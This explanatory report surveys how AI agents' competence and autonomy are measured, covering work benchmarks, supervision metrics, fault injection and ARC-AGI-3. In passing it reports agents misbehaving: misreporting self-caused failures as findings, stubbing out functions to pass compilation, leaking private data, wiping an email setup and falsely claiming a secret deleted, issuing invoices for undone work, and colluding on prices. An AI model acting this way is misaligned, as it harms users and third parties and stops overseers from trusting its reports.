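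Project length doesn't help to set the minimum level of competence either. Unlike on METR's tasks, the success rate here stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. In July, the agents still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Yet they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. A model's time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs it can do.

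### Two other tests of paid work

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare the Remote Labor Index with two benchmarks that are closer to office work. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. To build GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations done largely on computers from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, and had professionals write 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Agents work in a file system full of irrelevant documents, and Mercor deliberately made the tasks hard for models.

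| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Past freelance jobs | Written by professionals | Written by professionals |
| Typical output | Images, video, 3D models, audio | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | A language model, against a checklist |
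| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The February scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents predate Fable 5 and GPT-6, and current models probably do better, but the scores are still useful for comparing the tests. If the bar is 50%, GPT-5.2 counts as a working agent on GDPval, where it scored 71%, but falls far short on the Remote Labor Index, where it scored 2.5%.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval combines the 60% of comparisons in which judges preferred the model's work with the 14% they called a tie. They preferred the professional's work in the other 26%. The 74% is not an automation rate, because a judge can prefer one of two documents without thinking that either is fit to send to a client. Brand and Burnham also note that little is known about whether the judges on either benchmark thought like paying customers or reacted to how the work looked.

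### Would a perfect score mean full automation?

Brand and Burnham argue that it would not, because the tasks are too self-contained. On all three benchmarks, the agent gets a single set of instructions and hands in a result. The instructions don't change partway through, and the agent doesn't have to ask anyone to clarify them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply everything the agent needs and nothing else, while an employee has to find the right file among hundreds and know the company's policies. Brand and Burnham concede that such self-contained tasks are fairly realistic for freelance projects. They expect an agent with top scores to change office jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

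Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and they acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such jobs.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards that employees have to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the grading checklist items. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

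An agent can run an experiment and report a finding, satisfying most of a checklist, and still produce something unusable. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, when its own mistake had caused them.

A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer or competing models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so this fits the view that freelance projects are easier for agents than work inside an organisation. However, the choice of tasks weakens this evidence. Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly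 automates that step. If evaluators drop tasks once agents can do them, agents will keep failing the tasks that remain.

### Checklists, automatic judges and people

Both Epoch's checklist and the Remote Labor Index raise the question of who should score the work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. In 2025, METR found a similar problem with software, where agents scored lower when people judged the whole result than when tests did. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but usually not that another programmer could maintain the code or would want to.

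Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge. This judge is an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center tuned the judge until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two models that had not been used in the tuning.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
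|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the bar is 10%, both models count as working by the automatic judge's ratings but not by people's. The judge ranked models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but a legal threshold requires accurate absolute scores. The judge makes errors because an agent that cannot operate design software cannot inspect a design properly either. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, as anyone who opened the file would have noticed.

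The judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update included asking models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct answers. This is harder to do when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

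Models are nevertheless improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer models' rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's own staff would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

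### Defining autonomy by a threshold

A proposal from early 2026 tries to turn scores like these into a general definition. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task that it completes, without human help, at or above a chosen success rate. If SR(k) is the success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the required rate, then

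autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H.

They measure a task's complexity by grouping the low-level actions in an agent's run, such as clicks, into steps with a purpose, such as adjusting the fonts in a title, and counting the steps at the finest level. They prefer this to human working time, which also depends on how able the humans are. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring complexity levels, and it judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6% of the comparisons.

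An invented example shows how much depends on H. Two agents attempt tasks of one to eight steps, with these success rates:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96% | 93% | 88% | 82% | 70% | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| Agent B | 85% | 80% | 74% | 69% | 64% | 60% | 56% | 52% |

If H is 90%, agent A has an autonomy of two and agent B has zero. At 80%, A has four and B has two. At 50%, the order reverses, with A at six and B at eight. A regulator who wanted to prohibit the more autonomous agent would first have to choose H, because the ranking depends on it.

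Wang and colleagues let the user set the threshold H, which suits their purpose of helping people decide what to delegate. In their example, a user requires 80% success on implementing a learning algorithm, the agent falls short, and the system recommends splitting the job into simpler pieces that the agent can do reliably. A legislator, however, can't adjust the threshold for each job.

The formula also counts only the highest level that an agent passes, so an agent could score an autonomy of eight while failing most three-step tasks. This is plausible because the flat success rates on the Remote Labor Index suggest that difficulty need not rise steadily with the size of a job. Requiring the agent to pass every level up to k would fix this. The step count also comes from agents' own runs, so an agent that gives up after two steps could make a hard task look simple.

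Even a perfect measure of complexity would depend on which tasks researchers have collected. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks onto US occupations and found that most benchmarking effort goes to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they counted involved it. They found few tasks with more than six steps in most fields outside computing, business and office work, so a low autonomy score in those fields may reflect a shortage of hard tasks.

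### A strict bar and a lenient one

Client acceptance is an attractive criterion because it is something people want from an agent, but it gives a strange result when applied strictly to the whole range of freelance work. With any threshold above 2.5%, no working agents existed in October 2025, even though programmers were using coding agents every day and Willison could point to them as proof that agents worked.

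Much of the conflict comes from the choice of projects. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development, the programming of the parts of a website that users never see, because judges could not easily evaluate it in a web browser. This removed work that agents were already good at and left mostly visual work, which they did poorly. The benchmark also gives no credit for nearly finished work. A programmer can fix an agent's flawed code in a few minutes and still save time, but judges comparing finished deliverables count the same flaw as a failure.

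Counting partial success as enough would set the bar too low. If an agent only had to satisfy half of a checklist, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would count as working agents, even though Epoch AI would not have accepted anything they submitted. Partial success is useful only to someone who can find and fix what is wrong, and finding it can take expertise, as the experiment with the low token limit shows.

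The criterion gives more sensible answers when it applies to one kind of work at a time. Fable 5.1 counts as a working agent for making Epoch's basic charts but not for planning Epoch's research. In October 2025, some agents matched professionals at separating vocals from a recording, although the best of them failed 97.5% of projects overall. Each kind of work therefore has its own minimum competence, and a model with a low average across many kinds may still meet the minimum for some. A compute cap that held every model to the 2.5% success rate of October 2025 would still have allowed agents that did some paid jobs as well as the people who had been paid to do them.

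## How long can an agent operate without supervision?

METR and the Center for AI Safety leave an agent alone with its task and judge only the result, but most people who use agents answer the agents' questions, approve their actions and step in when something goes wrong. How many hours an agent can go without this help depends on its owner as well as the agent, which is a problem for using those hours to decide whether it counts as "working". A time horizon can't be used to set the threshold either, because it measures how long a task takes a human.

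### What the agent can do and what it may do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate them all with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

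| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent summarises documents on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for passwords, obstacles it can't resolve and consequential actions |
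| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five rows. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let an agent that can only use a calculator run all day unsupervised.

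*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, applies this distinction by grading what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. The system's capability sets the highest level of permission it can have. The company then chooses a level within that limit based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it.

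Both deployed systems are given autonomy one level below their competence. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job from a general goal (C4), but a person supervises it (A3) because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could complete tasks by itself (C3), but the company restricts it to giving advice (A2) because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo. The grades are the company's own judgements, not test results, but they show how an observer could underestimate the second system by inferring its competence from its behaviour.

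An agent may run unsupervised for a week because it is excellent or because its owner is careless. A scaffold that restarts the model whenever it stops can keep any model running indefinitely, so a minimum standard based only on unsupervised hours would exclude no model. A compute cap also doesn't affect permission to run unsupervised, which the owner grants after training and can change at any time.

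### Progress per intervention

A better quantity is the amount of acceptable work an agent completes for each time a person has to step in. Counting the first instruction as an intervention avoids dividing by zero when the agent needs nothing else:

progress per intervention = accepted work / number of human inputs.

Suppose a firm asks two invented agents to check supplier contracts against a new policy.

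| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 60 hours | 5 hours |
| Human inputs, including the first instruction | 3 | 5 |
| Average run between inputs | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Contracts checked to an acceptable standard | 6 | 40 |
| Acceptable contracts per input | 2 | 8 |

Agent A runs alone for twenty times as long as agent B, perhaps because it keeps rereading the same files. Agent B does four times as much work for each input, and most firms would prefer it.

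A one-word approval and an afternoon of repairs each count as one input, so it's better to record the minutes a person spends as well. The count also shouldn't include inputs the agent didn't need. If agent B's owner insisted on approving every file it opened, its score would fall sharply even though its competence hadn't changed.

Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation, which would deal with unnecessary inputs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who may approve or reject actions, then with one who may also give advice, and so on until the agent passes. The result is the least help the agent needs to reach the threshold, which is the human help, h, in the definition of a competence floor. The full procedure can take five rounds. Feng and colleagues present it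 as an early idea and did not try it out.

Like the time horizon, progress per intervention has no natural threshold, so someone still has to decide how much is enough.

### Agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

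People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had largely stopped approving each step and were watching for problems instead. An agent can therefore run for a long time without approvals and still be supervised.

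When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If both figures described the same sessions, successes per intervention would have risen by a factor of 2 × 5.4 / 3.3, or about 3.3. This is only a rough measure of progress per intervention, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

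People still did a good deal in these sessions. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent stopped itself most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and sometimes to ask for a password or other access (12%). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

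In the same report, the agent took about ten actions for each prompt from the user, with about five for novices and twelve for experts. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work and the models they used. After controlling for these and several other factors, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point scale of expertise added about 9% to the number of actions per prompt, or roughly 40% from bottom to top. More actions do not necessarily mean more progress, but sessions with novices also reached verified success less often, 15% of the time compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. The same agent gets further per intervention with a user who knows the subject, so a minimum defined this way has to specify the user as well.

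### Running a business alone

Simulated businesses remove the user almost entirely. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. Every model they tested failed in some runs. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced at message 245 of 1,076 that the business was closing. It spent part of the remaining run sending emergency emails about the fees it was still paying. If running time is the only measure, the agent operated without supervision for the whole run.

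Current models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and scores each model by its final bank balance. Every model that lasts the year has run unsupervised for the same simulated time, so they differ only in their balances. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result. Whether any of these models counts as a working agent depends on whether the standard is staying in business or matching a good manager.

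An agent can also finish with a good balance after doing things its owner would have stopped. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three models running competing vending machines began coordinating prices when they could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Agents have made less progress with real customers. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but made no sales. The results show that agents can work unsupervised for 77 hours and achieve little, but they are weak evidence that the agents were incompetent, because most human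 founders would also be losing money after three days.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial, in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours. They earned nothing. Almost all put themselves to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours without a break. The agent built on Qwen 3.8 was busier, and sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial, in which the agent made 1,129 tool calls and gained five users for an existing app, but no revenue.

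People chose the type of business in the vending simulations, and in the real trials they arranged the money, accounts and computers. Afterwards, they also had to void the invoices and shut down the email accounts. An accurate count of interventions would include those made after the run. Final results alone reveal little about why an agent failed. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations of different sizes, notes that some evaluations now report rates of progress along the way.

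### One engineer and sixty-four agents

Software offers the most impressive case of progress with little supervision. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, for around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. At 230 working days a year, that is about 690 days of engineering for 11 days of one engineer's supervision, or roughly 60 to 1.

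The estimate may be generous, since it comes from an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic model. But the result appears to be real, because Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found strong signs that it was already running on the new version.

Sumner supervised the agents for most of the 11 days, monitoring their output and changing the process when it produced bad code. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then had the agents try the method on three files. The full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents were using commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, and Sumner added a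 rule telling the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. At the end, Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged the result, which turned out to have 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did).

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, attributes only 88 of 6,755 recorded changes to Sumner's own computer. That would be one human change for every 76 by agents, but the count leaves out his most important interventions, because new rules for the agents aren't recorded as his work.

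The agents also relied on years of human work. The old code specified what the new code had to do, and an existing test suite ran over a million checks on the result. Few jobs have such a complete definition of success. The ratio of 60 to 1 is good evidence about translating well-tested software, but weak evidence about how far the same agents would get per intervention in other work, such as running a shop.

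### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents have no test suite and people actively cause trouble. In February 2026 the team set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that gives a model persistent memory, scheduled tasks and access to messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own storage, an email account and access to a Discord chat server, and could run any command on its virtual machine. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them.

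Many of the failures came from misjudging whom to obey and how far to go. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a social security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. A researcher asked an agent he or she did not own to delete a secret message, but the agent had no tool for deleting email. It suggested the drastic alternative of wiping its own email set-up, and did so after the researcher approved. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the provider's server.

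The researchers also produced the kind of endless loop that makes running time a poor measure. They told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and the conversation lasted at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, so cost would not have forced it to stop. In response to another request, an agent started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen if it had ten files to monitor this way, it correctly listed wasted resources as a problem but left the programs running.

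Shapira and colleagues place the agents at level two of Reuth Mirsky's scale, which runs from zero to five. An agent at level two can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, and one at level three can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents could send email and manage files alone, but they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

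The agents also asked for help too much. They rarely used their scheduled tasks to pursue a goal, and tended to request detailed instructions even after their owners told them to act independently. A faulty scheduler may explain some of this, but the pattern continued after it was repaired. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often it happens. Newer models may well do better.

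### Does knowing when to hand over belong in the definition?

For an owner, an agent's ability to flag its own failures can matter as much as its success rate. Suppose two agents each do 100 jobs and get 90 right. Checking a job takes six minutes and redoing it takes an hour. The first agent flags the ten jobs it got wrong, and only those, so the owner spends ten hours redoing them. The second reports that all 100 are finished, so the owner must also spend ten hours checking them, for a total of 20 hours.

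Flagging problems isn't enough, because an agent that asked about everything would never conceal a failure but would be useless. It has to ask at the right moments, and there is some evidence that models can do this to a degree. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic could not tell whether the questions came when they were needed.

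The scaffold can also supply part of the ability. A rule that every payment needs a signature works even if the model cannot recognize that payments are risky. Sumner's tests and reviewing agents caught many errors that the agents writing the code had missed. If handing over were part of the definition of a working agent, the minimum competence required would depend on how many such safeguards the owner had installed.

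The stronger reason to leave knowing when to hand over out of the definition is that agents that act without recognising their limits are among those a compute cap is supposed to prevent. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study deleted files, disclosed private messages and started programs that ran indefinitely, which nobody had asked for. A definition that required good judgement about when to stop would class these agents as not working and set the minimum competence above theirs. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Knowing when to hand over belongs in the definition of an agent that an owner can safely leave alone, which is a more demanding standard than being able to act.

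## Can an agent recover when it meets an obstacle it has not seen before?

An agent that works alone for long enough will meet an obstacle its developers didn't prepare it for, such as a website with a new layout or a file it can't open. These obstacles fall into five kinds, according to what it takes to recover from them.

| Obstacle | Example | What recovery demands |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | A search service times out | Trying again or finding a substitute |
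| An interface has changed | A database now returns prices in cents instead of euros | Noticing the change and adapting to it |
| Information or permission is missing | The agent has no password for the payroll folder | Finding another legitimate source, or asking |
| The task rests on a false premise | A user wants to cancel an order that nobody placed | Doubting the instructions |
| The agent has made a mistake | It deleted the wrong column twenty steps ago | Finding the mistake and undoing its effects |

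Some obstacles are much easier to notice than others. A timeout usually comes with an error message, but a price in the wrong unit looks like any other price.

### The recovery ratio

Researchers measure recovery by fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose and counting how many tasks the agent still completes. The result can be expressed as

recovery ratio = success rate with a fault injected / success rate without it.

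*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio, with a maximum of 1, for failing tools, changed interfaces and reworded instructions.

Suppose two agents process expense claims, and each completes 80 of 100 when everything works, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. A tester then makes the currency-conversion service fail once during each claim. Agent A still completes 72 claims, but agent B completes only 24, so their recovery ratios are 0.9 (72/80) and 0.3 (24/80).

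How much this matters depends on how often obstacles occur. If S is the ordinary success rate, r the recovery ratio and q the share of jobs that contain an obstacle, then

overall success = S × (1 − q + q × r).

| Share of jobs with an obstacle | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 72% | 24% |

Even a very weak agent can have a perfect ratio, so a definition of "working" based on recovery also needs a minimum ordinary success rate.

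### What happens when tools fail

Results from fault injection tests range from reassuring to very poor. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They injected faults, such as failed logins, with a 20% probability. Most models scored close to the maximum both when tools failed and when interfaces changed. Their scores differed more when the instructions were reworded.

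In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found far more damage. They used a language model to sort 57,240 public discussions about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, and then injected faults in the proportions people had reported. Two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss attempted 25 tasks under three scaffolds. Their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, so calling the same tool again usually didn't help. Iannillo and colleagues describe this mix of faults as a stress test, since people are more likely to report a lasting fault than one that goes away.

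*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolMaze to test nine models on 400 tasks, first without faults and then with four kinds of fault. Each fault is either visible, returning an error message, or hidden, returning a plausible but wrong value. It is also either passing, disappearing when the agent tries again, or lasting. The table gives recovery ratios calculated from the models' success rates.

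| Model | Success without faults | Visible, passing | Visible, lasting | Hidden, passing | Hidden, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

If the bar is a ratio of 0.5, all four models pass when the fault is visible and passing, and all four fail otherwise.

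DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a ratio of 0.97 for visible, passing faults, well above Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although its ordinary score was lower than Claude's. The difference nearly vanished when Zhu and colleagues added a prompt that warned the models that tools might fail and advised them on what to do. Claude's success rate with these faults rose from 49% to 75.5%, almost its ordinary score. Its low ratio had mostly reflected its default behavior, so a tester who didn't try the warning would have underestimated it. The warning also helped with hidden, passing faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with these rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, still well below its ordinary 71%.

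Hidden faults are dangerous because agents use bad data without noticing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents answered correctly 46% of the time, failed honestly 37% of the time and confidently asserted something false 17% of the time. False answers were most common, at 38%, when a tool returned only part of the data and no error. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had received only half the rows.

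Kaynar and colleagues then added a second, stronger model and a set of automatic checks to supervise the agents. Correct answers rose to 56%, but false answers based on partial data fell only from 38% to 32%. The checks could catch a number that appeared in none of the agent's data, but not a sum that the agent had added correctly from incomplete data.

Agents seem to find it harder to notice and identify a fault than to fix it. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that contained faults but could still be solved, and the best model solved 51%. On average, the models solved 58% of tasks when a tool returned its result in an unexpected format, and 42% when the tool no longer matched its documentation. Five models then retried the tasks they had failed in a sample of 200. Ten more rounds of interaction raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage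 points, while a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. A scaffold that diagnosed faults well could therefore considerably lower the minimum competence a model needs to work as an agent.

All five groups put their faults in the tools, so they leave false premises in the user's own request largely untested.

Evidence on model size suggests that recovery improves more slowly than ordinary ability. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, the 120-billion-parameter model retained no more of its ordinary score, proportionally, than the 20-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in ordinary success but only 5 in recovery. If this pattern holds generally, a definition of agency that requires recovery sets a higher minimum competence. However, the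 samples are small, and none of the five experiments included GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or anything newer.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

An agent's mistakes stay in the record that the model reads before each new step, and they can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model saw one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

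Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly but still performed worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because developers train models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since leading models now reason this way, the effect may matter less for them than for small models that answer directly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports performance losses of 10–62% after mistakes in the conversation, and no strong link between how well a model performs initially and how much these mistakes affect it.

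Deleting a mistake from an agent's record can make recovery harder when the effects of the mistake remain. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments used planted histories with no environment behind them. In real work, if an agent deletes the wrong file and the scaffold then removes that step from its record, the file is still gone and the agent can no longer tell why. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a call that has just failed, similarly notes that clearing the record removes what leads the model to repeat the call, but also the information about what went wrong.

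Agents nevertheless correct many of their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 naturally occurring errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, but the web recordings had no screenshots, so reviewers may have missed some recoveries.

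In the invoice example used earlier to define the floor, a scaffold that repaired half of all errors was enough to make the small model a working agent. Duan and colleagues' agents repaired about half of their errors themselves. But they ran on fairly strong models, and a model near the floor might repair far fewer.

### Games without instructions

Broken tools are fairly familiar obstacles, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and has several levels of increasing difficulty. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent gets no instructions and isn't told the objective, so it has to try actions to learn what they do, infer what counts as winning and plan accordingly.

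ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games. The score compares the agent's efficiency with theirs. As *Schema* (2026) sets out, the credit for a completed level is

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15, where h is the typical number of actions a person needed and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing.

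In 2026 scores rose from under 8% to 100% in about four months. The table lists a selection from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
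| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

The scoring formula exaggerates the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the gap is weaker evidence of a minimum level of competence than it appears. An agent that finished every level with three times as many actions as a person would score only 11%, even though it had overcome every obstacle. The share of levels completed would better indicate whether an agent can recover at all.

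Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% under one that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning between steps. GPT-5.6's low July score may also reflect the test setup. OpenAI said that two additional settings would have put the model ahead of Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

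Part of the difficulty of the ARC-AGI-3 games was visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these text versions. The imitations weren't exact, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but a model could evidently do badly on the original games without being bad at discovering rules.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games, like real tasks, require an agent to cope with novelty and ambiguity, plan and adapt. It also acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. An agent can usually experiment safely in a game, but if it experiments with a company's payroll, it may do damage it can't undo.

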